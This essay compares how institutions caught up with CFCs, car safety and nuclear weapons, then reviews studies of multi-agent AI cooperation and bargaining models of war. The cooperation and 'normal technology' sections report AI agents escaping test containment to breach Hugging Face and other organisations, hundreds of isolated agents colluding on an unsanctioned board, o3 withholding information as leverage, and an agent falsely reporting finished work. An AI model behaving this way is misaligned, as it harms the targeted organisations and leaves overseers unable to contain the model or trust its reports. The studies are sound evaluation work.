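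The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. A wider agreement took until 1987, two years after British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, although scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone loss.

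Most of the usual obstacles were small in the case of CFCs. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made waiting for others to act less attractive. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay to comply. Even so, the Antarctic ozone layer is expected to recover only around 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere.

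Car safety took a less direct route. According to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a car was in 1896. *Road manslaughter* describes the first response to road deaths as teaching people to use the road properly, on the assumption that they lacked knowledge and skill. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who had seen the facial injuries that crashes caused, urged manufacturers to protect the people inside the car. Twenty years later, many drivers still believed they were safer if a crash threw them clear. Carmakers long denied that the design of their cars affected deaths. Geels and Penna find that the carmakers gave way reluctantly in the mid-1960s, under pressure from the public and policymakers. Ralph Nader had just published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and around 50,000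 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

The car industry changed more thoroughly in the late 1980s, when buyers began to want safe cars. Geels and Penna think an industry is unlikely to change this deeply unless the change also makes economic sense. When it does, regulation and profit both favor the change, as they did with DuPont. Part of the delay was technical. The airbag dates from 1953 and the federal requirement for front airbags from 1998, but the early design wasn't usable until engineers built a crash sensor that could fill the bag in under 30 milliseconds.

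Institutions did very well as measured by deaths per mile driven. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the CDC, the US public health agency, reports that deaths per 100 million miles fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, even though Americans were driving ten times as many miles by the end of that period. Most of the fall came before 1966, when the federal safety programme began. Better roads, driver licensing and experience may account for much of it, and a history that looks only for the first big law would miss them. Institutions can also fall behind again after catching up. Kazaleh and colleagues report that annual road deaths rose by 22.9% between 2010 and 2022.

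Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb warned of an arms race before its first use. A plan for international control failed in 1946. Fallout from an American test in 1954 injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public pressure to stop testing grew. But the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement quickly only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

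The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. So the superpowers banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and continued testing underground. Over the next quarter-century the world's stockpile roughly doubled, to about 70,000 warheads. Later treaties and the end of the Cold War brought deep cuts, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

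The causes of delay explain the differences fairly well. Ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers, and there was a way to make cooperation worthwhile. Nuclear arms control needed agreement between rivals who each feared the other would cheat, and it advanced mainly where compliance was easy to check. Accidents or visible damage preceded all three rules, though the American spray-can ban shows that a government can sometimes act on theory alone.

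### Did technology lead in the long run?

Three famous cases can't show how often institutions catch up. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked. Including climate change would make the record look worse, since yearly carbon dioxide emissions are far higher now than when governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. To estimate a base rate, researchers would need a list of dangerous technologies chosen without knowing how each case turned out.

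The closest thing to systematic evidence covers a much longer period. Seshat is a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of hundreds of past societies, generally century by century. In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used it to test 17 explanations of why societies became larger, more hierarchical and more elaborately governed. They checked which features of a society predicted greater complexity later. The best predictors were productive agriculture and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

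In that sense technology led and organisation followed. *Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution* (Shin and colleagues, 2020), which analyses the same databank, suggests a more mutual relationship. Societies first grew in population and territory. Past a certain size, they changed mostly in writing, record-keeping, money and administration, and these improvements then made further growth possible. Growth may therefore stall until administration catches up, much as Homer-Dixon's argument would predict.

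Neither study measures social competence, since an empire can score very high on complexity while ruling by force. The importance of cavalry suggests that some institutions caught up under military pressure, because societies that failed to organise against better-armed neighbours could lose their independence. If so, the historical record gives little reason to expect institutions to adapt peacefully. Data by the century also cannot show a lag of twenty or fifty years, which is the kind that matters for AI.

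### The case that institutions have time

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that the speed of institutions should be compared with AI's deployment rather than its capabilities, because AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. That leaves individuals, firms and governments many chances to intervene along the way. They expect the effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep rising as fast as METR's time horizons suggest.

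*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own limit on speed. A model that passes the bar exam, for instance, is not yet a product lawyers can rely on, and legal work involves more than answering exam questions. Factories that switched to electric power had to reorganise before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

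His evidence is that people use AI far less than their access to it would allow. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The standard cautionary example is radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

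If this is right, the 16-fold growth in task length that could occur during the EU's postponement is a poor measure of the damage the postponement does. Employers would still be working out how to use the older models, and regulators could watch them do it. The workers' compensation case fits this view, because machines injured people in large numbers only after industry had spread, which took decades.

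However, the adoption figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they are averages and more than a year old. OpenAI's staff already hand research tasks to agents, so AI may be doing a lot of work in one influential place while most offices barely use it. Some slow habits can also change abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, so part of what had looked like reluctance was apparently the inconvenience of choosing a model from a menu.

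A more serious difficulty is that some harms don't require wide adoption. Road deaths and ozone loss grew with the number of cars and spray cans, so slower adoption would have given institutions more time to respond. But nuclear weapons destroyed two cities when one government had only a handful of them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic models that breached three other organisations did so during tests, before any customer or regulator had a chance to intervene. These incidents caused limited damage, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that risk begins with deployment, unless "deployment" includes the developer's internal testing.

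Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the safeguards around the models failed, and that they recommend better safeguards. They think people can control AI systems without first making sure the systems have the right goals, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The summer's escapes count against that last judgment, since specialists at two leading companies had failed to contain their own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

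The barriers they describe don't hold everyone back equally. Doctors have to consider malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation before they rely on a chatbot, but a criminal can use the same model to break into a hospital's network without considering any of these. The hospital's defenders may need a budget, a supplier and permission to change old systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Slow diffusion gives institutions more time to prepare for harms that come from mass use, but it can also slow down the people defending against other harms.

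## Whether AI systems cooperate as well as they solve technical problems

The gap between technical and social ability may also exist within AI systems. An agent that writes good software can still work poorly with another agent, and this matters more as people give larger jobs to groups of agents. Since 2025, several research teams have tested how well language models work together. The clearest tests either compare a team's results with those of one agent doing the same total work or score teamwork separately from technical skill.

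### Programming in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) presents 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task asks for two new features in the same program. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing code that contains all of them. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change overlapping code, so programmers who don't coordinate are likely to make conflicting changes.

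In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. In the cooperative condition, two agents running on the same model each build one. They work in separate copies of the program and can't see each other's changes, but they can exchange messages at any time. Software then merges their work, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

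These success rates follow from the researchers' counts of completed tasks:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues call the shortfall of paired agents the coordination gap. They report a joint success rate of 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a loss of roughly 50% for the leading models. Their summary gives an average loss of 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the counts, since pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents across all five models. The loss is 41% in an analysis that weights each level of difficulty equally. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but every model did worse in pairs.

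The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 69% with two to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced clashes over the same lines of code, but switching messaging off did not significantly change the success rate. One pair exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, while extending a function that sorts items into groups. They agreed on who would edit which lines but never settled whether the function should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same by default, and one agent reported the wrong setting without the other noticing.

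The researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts to find out why the pairs failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program contained no such check. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, such as when one agent did not answer the other's direct question. These causes match understanding, commitment and communication, three of the four capabilities in Dafoe and colleagues' account of cooperation. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers assigned each cause by judgment.

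Khatua and colleagues write that adding teammates typically makes human teams more productive, but they tested no human pairs. Two engineers who could send messages but not see each other's code might also do worse than one engineer working alone, especially on features that change only about 52 lines on average. The experiment therefore shows that pairs of agents do worse than single agents, but not that they cooperate worse than people would under the same restrictions.

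### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed an experiment that removed almost every reason for cooperation to fail. Ten copies of one model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The researchers divide 100 pieces of information among them, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Agents can send pieces without penalty and keep a copy. An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself, so helping a colleague doesn't change its own revenue, but the researchers instruct every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

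The obvious best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204 on average, which the researchers took as the optimum.

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the optimum, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. A low score could mean that agents did not know how to do the task or that they did not help each other. To tell which, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the agents have to decide whether to answer, so a low score suggests that they withheld answers. When software answers every request truthfully, the agents only have to ask for the right things and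 submit their tasks, so a low score suggests inability.

| Model | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

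(All figures are percentages of the optimum.)

o3 did nearly perfectly when its questions were answered automatically, so it could do the task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly by withholding information. The notes o3 wrote before acting support this in its case. About 39% of them mentioned withholding or leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote anything like this. Such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but here they match what the agents did.

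The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and it answered about 95% of requests without automation. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software began making the requests, but it seems more likely that o3-mini was overwhelmed by messages than that it refused to help. Withholding also doesn't explain all of o3's shortfall. When software made the requests, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information.

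The results don't establish that more capable models cooperate less, although the paper's title suggests it. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was close to zero (*r* = 0.16), and eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable, performed best. The experiment does show that a model can fail to help even when it is able to do the job, has instructions to cooperate, and loses nothing by helping.

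### When cooperation has a price

Helping often does cost something, and then an agent has a reason to refuse. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, put models into a public goods game, in which each player can give to a common pot or keep its money and benefit from what others give. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round an agent receives *e* = 20 tokens and contributes some amount *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the *N* members of the group, so each member ends this stage with

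*π*<sub>*i*</sub> = (20 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / *N*.

If all seven agents are in one group and give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one gives nothing while the other six give everything, it ends up with about 47. If nobody gives anything, each has 20. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish each other and one whose members cannot. Punishing costs the punisher one token and the target three.

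Four conventional models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models (o1-mini, o1-preview and three settings of o3-mini) contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini contributed the least, with its agents giving five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. People in the 2006 experiment that the game was based on averaged 18.3. They mostly enforced cooperation by punishing, whereas the models more often used rewards.

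In the same results, more reasoning did not always make models more selfish. The contributions of o3-mini rose with reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting and o1-preview each had only one run, so this trend is weak evidence too. The prompts also gave the agents no cooperative goal. A model that works out that keeping its tokens earns it the most has understood the game correctly, so its low contribution shows inclination rather than a lack of skill.

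Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, found no such effect in a much larger sample. They had 41 models with publicly available weights play six economic games, including a public goods game and one in which players share a limited resource. They scored each result from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone acts selfishly. On average, models that reason at length came at least as close to the group's best outcome as models that don't. A model ten times larger came about 0.06 closer to it.

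The choice of game mattered far more. In a game where everyone's payoff depends on the least effort any player makes, 64% of results were near the group's best outcome, compared with 0.5% in the shared-resource game. A model's "cooperativeness" is therefore hard to express in one number. Kumar and colleagues report that behaviour in the games predicts how good a scientific report a team of agents writes, even after allowing for general ability. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they did not test the leading commercial systems.

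### Scoring teamwork on its own

Most of these experiments put agents in short or simple situations. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) instead tests teams of three agents in a survival game called ALEM, where the agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some goals need only one agent, while others require two or three to act on the same target at the same moment, or one to finish, within a short time, what another has begun. The game scores the two kinds of goal separately.

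The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and 11 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with each team made up of copies of one model. On average the teams earned about 6% of the possible reward. These are some of the results on the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum for each kind of goal:

| Team | Individual goals | Joint goals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
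| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Average of the 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents trained on the game itself | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro at individual goals but much worse at joint ones, where even the far smaller Gemma model did better. GPT-5.4's agents rarely completed a joint task, even though they traded items with each other more often than Gemini's agents did, an average of 49 times per game compared with 29.

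The only direct comparison with people comes from a human team that played the same game. The team beat Gemini 3.1 Pro easily on individual goals but by only 1.4 points on joint ones, so on this setting Gemini trailed the team more in technical skill than in teamwork. This was one session by three people who had helped design the game, and they stopped after 455 of 10,000 possible steps, so they might have scored much higher with more time. On the easiest setting, they led Gemini by 10 points on joint goals.

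Communication mattered a great deal in ALEM. Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for joint goals fell from 17.5 to 5.3. The contrast with CooperBench may arise because agents in ALEM see the area around them and their teammates' condition, so they can often check whether a message is accurate. The programming agents in CooperBench had to trust whatever their partner told them.

Reasoning also helped in ALEM, where Gemini's score for joint goals fell to 9.7 when the researchers reduced its reasoning to the minimum. Agents that complete a joint task in ALEM share in the reward, so thinking ahead leads them to cooperate, whereas in a public goods game it can lead them to keep their tokens. Whether reasoning helps or harms cooperation may depend mostly on how much the agent gives up by cooperating.

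All six teams that combined different AI models scored lower on joint goals, by an average of 3.3 points, than the same models did when each played with copies of itself. This matters in practice because agents acting for different firms or governments will often run on different models.

### The same model, a smaller loss

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used 32 simple puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid or arranging items to satisfy a list of rules. They gave one agent the whole puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half the information each and let them talk. For a model *M* and a puzzle *T*, each scored from 0 to 1,

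tax(*M*, *T*) = (solo score) − (pair's score).

The puzzles are easy for a single agent with all the information, so the difference measures how much dividing the information reduces success. The 11 models were GPT-5 and four smaller OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success. The loss shrank steadily as capability rose, but it did not disappear. Spatial puzzles caused the largest losses, probably because one wrong step ruins the rest of a path.

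Pairs that failed tended to state facts that appeared in neither half of the puzzle, neglect to ask for information they lacked, answer before combining what they knew, or accept an answer without checking it.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear in both this study and CooperBench. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the puzzles, so working as a pair can have lowered their score by at most 0.07. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loss can have been at most 0.13. In CooperBench, the same two models completed over 40% fewer programming tasks in pairs than alone. Since the models did not change, most of that difference must come from the tasks and the working conditions. Either agent can check a puzzle's one short answer, whereas a program has many parts that have to fit together, and neither agent could see the parts the other was writing.

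### A deficit, a product of the set-up, or a lag

These results may show a real deficit in cooperative competence. The best evidence comes from cases where models with roughly equal technical skill differ in how well they cooperate, as with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in ALEM, or where an agent demonstrably could do the task, as with o3. But the deficit can't be inherent in language models, because other models from the same period don't have it. It may reflect how particular companies trained their models.

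Much of the shortfall might instead come from prompts and tools. Khatua and colleagues ran their agents on software designed for a single programmer, with messaging added. Sun and colleagues recovered 38% of the loss on their puzzles, plus or minus 14 points, just by adding instructions about asking, combining and checking. In the experiment where agents lost nothing by helping, a small bonus for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. But when Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt to prevent the failures they saw, it made only a marginal difference.

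People also need rules and incentives to cooperate, so AI agents that need them aren't necessarily worse at cooperating. Companies give their staff job descriptions, shared files and bonuses to help them work together, and people in public goods experiments usually contribute less over time unless they can punish those who don't contribute. Agents may differ from people in how much of this support they need, but only an experiment that gave both the same support could measure that.

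The remaining possibility is that cooperation lags behind technical skill and later models will close the gap. Two findings support this: stronger models lost less on the puzzles, and larger models did better in economic games. In programming, more skilled models also succeeded more often when working together. Two GPT-5 agents completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 22% for a single Qwen3-Coder agent. But the share lost did not fall as regularly with skill, and in ALEM larger models did not consistently coordinate better than smaller ones.

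None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, and the public-goods results are from early 2025. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the specific percentages may already be out of date.

Developers can train AI agents for some kinds of cooperation. A computer can check whether a merged program passes its tests, so developers can reward a team of agents for joint success much as they reward one agent for solving a problem. But training doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate well. After three billion steps of practice in the game ALEM, the best agents that Tessera and colleagues trained specially for it earned only 18% of the possible reward on the hardest setting.

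Deciding what to reward is harder when the parties want different things. The owner of two programming agents wants a working program from both. But if one agent buys for a hospital and another sells for a drug company, their owners would score the same deal differently, and that problem would remain even if programming agents worked together perfectly.

The evidence supports parts of all three explanations. Models differ in how well they cooperate, and the conditions they work under account for much of the loss. The gap between cooperation and technical skill will probably narrow where agents share a goal and someone can check the result. There is much less reason to expect this where their interests conflict, which is the case that matters most for war and coercion.

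### Persuasion and collective attacks

AI systems already have some strong social skills. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuasion uses two of the abilities that cooperation depends on, understanding and communication. It doesn't require commitment, because the persuader can leave once the other person has agreed. It also doesn't have to benefit the person being persuaded. Persuasion is easier to train than cooperation because each conversation ends with a result that developers can measure, such as a donation or a changed opinion. An agent could therefore become excellent at persuading people without becoming reliable at keeping its promises to them.

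The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more worrying exception to the view that agents can't work together. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack, although nobody had designed them to work as a team for that purpose.

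The incident doesn't show that agents cooperate efficiently, because nobody compared them with the same number of agents working without messages, or with one agent given the same total time. Large groups can also succeed at some tasks despite poor coordination. If 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of success and only one has to succeed, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. But if two agents build parts of a program that both have to work, and each independently gets its part right 70% of the time, the program works only 49% of the time.

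It is hard to say with confidence whether persuasion and collusion are ahead of reliable cooperation, because researchers have measured them in different ways. The persuasion study compared AI with human experts, most of the cooperation studies compared agents with other agents, and the attack was an accident with no comparison. The case is strongest for persuasion, because AI has beaten skilled people at it, while pairs of agents have repeatedly done worse than one agent alone. A single incident shows that collusion can happen but is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

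AI agents could coordinate too unreliably for a hospital to depend on them and still coordinate well enough to endanger it. A hospital that relies on several agents to manage its drug supplies needs them to work together every day, but a collective attack by agents could do harm by succeeding just once.

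## How rapid technical change can lead to large conflict

The gap between technical capability and social competence can cause a war only if it stops governments from reaching a deal that both would prefer to fighting. One explanation political scientists give for this failure depends on how fast power shifts from one side to the other.

### Why rivals fight when they could settle

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides value, so two governments could do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome they expect from a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do this. Even a government that expects to gain more from a war than it loses could get the same gain from a settlement with smaller losses. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops an attack, but not why attacking is better than a deal. Fearon set aside leaders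 who are irrational and leaders who let others suffer the losses, though he thought the second kind very important in practice.

One of his answers is private information. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. The first country doesn't know whether its rival has a 40% or a 70% chance of winning. A weak rival would settle for 0.32 (40% of the remaining 0.8), while a strong one would insist on 0.56. Offering 0.56 guarantees peace and leaves the first country with 0.44. Offering 0.32 leaves it with 0.68 if the rival is weak, but if the rival is strong, it leads to a war from which the first country can expect only 0.24. The lower offer has the higher expected value if the chance that the rival is strong is below about 55%. The rival can't fix this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak rival would say the same. AI may make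 this problem worse, since companies often haven't released the most capable systems.

Another answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Rivals for a throne would both be better off drawing lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, than fighting, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

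Powell thinks private information is a poor explanation for some wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then both sides usually know each other's strength. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more confident about his aims and less willing to accommodate him, so better information made war more likely.

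### When a falling chance of victory leads to war

A simple model shows why the speed of change matters. A declining country and a rising one dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of value each year, and each values next year's unit at a fraction *d* of this year's. The whole prize is therefore worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 if *d* = 0.9. The winner of a war keeps the prize permanently. The declining country would win with probability *p* if it fought now, and the war would reduce its payoff by *c*, so fighting now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

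If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls by *s*. The rising country will then offer just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most that peace can give the declining country is the entire unit this year, followed by that smaller amount. It attacks if

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d*[(*p* − *s*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*],

which simplifies to

*p* + *ds*/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *c*(1 − *d*).

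With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 1, the declining country attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than about 0.056. A fall of 0.10 in one year therefore leads to war, but the same fall spread evenly over two years does not. The difference is clearest in the payments that would keep the peace:

| Payment needed in | Falls by 0.10 in one year | Falls by 0.05 in each of two years |
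|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Second year | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Each later year | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The prize yields only 1 a year, so the rising country can't give the declining country 1.40. It could promise to make up the difference later, but by then the declining country would be too weak to enforce the promise. If the decline is slower, the rising country has a reason to keep giving for more years.

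The assumption that the country making the offer keeps everything that peace saves comes from Powell's basic bargaining model, although he treats the loss from war as a share of the prize rather than a fixed amount. If the declining country could instead claim all the savings from peace in later years, and war also lost the rising country 1, the threshold would be about 0.26 rather than 0.056. A custom of treating weakened rivals generously could therefore prevent some wars, if governments expected it to last.

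Powell concludes more generally that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in three situations that people usually treat separately. The first is preventive war, as in this model. The second is a pre-emptive attack, where whoever strikes first gains an advantage, so holding back gives that advantage to the enemy. The third is a dispute over something that affects future strength, such as the Golan Heights. He also describes a separate cause of war, in which a government attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once.

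### What enforcement and verification change

In the example, fighting now is worth 5 to the declining country and 3 to the rising one (a 40% chance of a prize worth 10, minus 1 for the losses from war). An agreement that gave the declining country 0.55 a year forever would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to the rising country, so both would prefer it to war. But once the declining country's chance of winning had fallen to 50%, it would accept 0.4 a year rather than fight. The rising country could then cut the yearly amount to 0.4 and gain 0.15 a year, worth 1.5 in total. The agreement would hold if the rising country would lose more than 1.5 by breaking it, for instance because other countries would stop trading with it.

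Verification is useful for a different kind of agreement, one that limits the shift in power itself. The rising country might promise not to build the weapon that would change the balance, and its rival would then need to discover any violation while it could still respond. If inspectors could reliably find a secret programme before it had lowered the rival's chance of winning by 0.056, the rival would not need to attack in advance. But inspection works only if the rival is able and willing to act on a violation it discovers.

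Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point to a weakness in the theory. If a declining country attacks because it can't trust its rival's promises, it isn't clear why the two would make peace before one of them is destroyed, since the rival's promises are no more trustworthy after some fighting than before. Most wars end with both countries still in existence, so the commitment problem can't be the full explanation.

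### The record of preventive wars

Some wars fit the model well. In 1914, German generals expected Russia's military expansion, due to finish around 1917, to ruin their war plans. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, favoured fighting sooner rather than later, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the decision to go to war. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, when an American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves and American shipyards were building a much larger navy.

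The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a more awkward case. The American government said it was acting to stop Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons programmes it described did not exist. United Nations inspectors were in the country until days before the invasion and had found no stockpiles. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that preventive wars require uncertainty about whether a rival is secretly developing weapons, because the threat of attack is usually enough to prevent a programme that can be clearly seen. If they are right, verification matters even more than the simple model implies, but Iraq shows that accurate inspections don't help when the other side won't believe them.

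Large shifts in power have also passed without war. The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them. The Soviet Union lost its position in Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1991 without attacking the West. After 1945 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and knew the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. Some Americans called for a preventive attack, but their government decided against one.

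The model can explain these cases, since Britain's relative decline took decades and a war between nuclear powers would have been ruinous. But nobody measured *s*, *p* or *c* in advance, and anyone who chooses their values afterwards can make the model fit almost any outcome. As with the histories of dangerous technologies, a fair test would need cases chosen without knowing how they ended. Leaders who want a war for other reasons also have an incentive to call it preventive, so their statements are poor evidence.

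In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. They are often present without a war following, and predicting which dispute will turn violent is like predicting a coin toss. If he is right, a rapid technical change could make wars more likely on average even if nobody could say which ones it had caused.

### Nuclear rivalry without great-power war

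The best-known objection to the idea that powerful technology leads to large wars is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a large war directly against each other, even though nuclear weapons technology changed quickly and the two governments distrusted each other.

The model suggests one reason. If the cost of war to the declining country is above 5, half the total value of the prize, it will not attack however fast its chance of winning falls. Fighting would be worth less than 6 − 5 = 1 to it, and the rising country could offer it 1 immediately. The cost of a nuclear war would be far higher than 5. But this protection depends on both sides being able to strike back. A government that expected to destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used might think a war would do it little harm, and Clarke and Whittlestone warn that AI could help locate hidden nuclear forces.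 Governments are also most tempted to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it has produced a working arsenal.

Eight decades of peace are also weaker evidence about the risk than they seem. Two rival governments have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If a war between them had a 1% chance of starting each year, there would be a 46% chance of getting through 77 years without one. If the yearly chance were 3%, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 10%. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether the arrangement was very safe or whether it was fairly dangerous and people were lucky.

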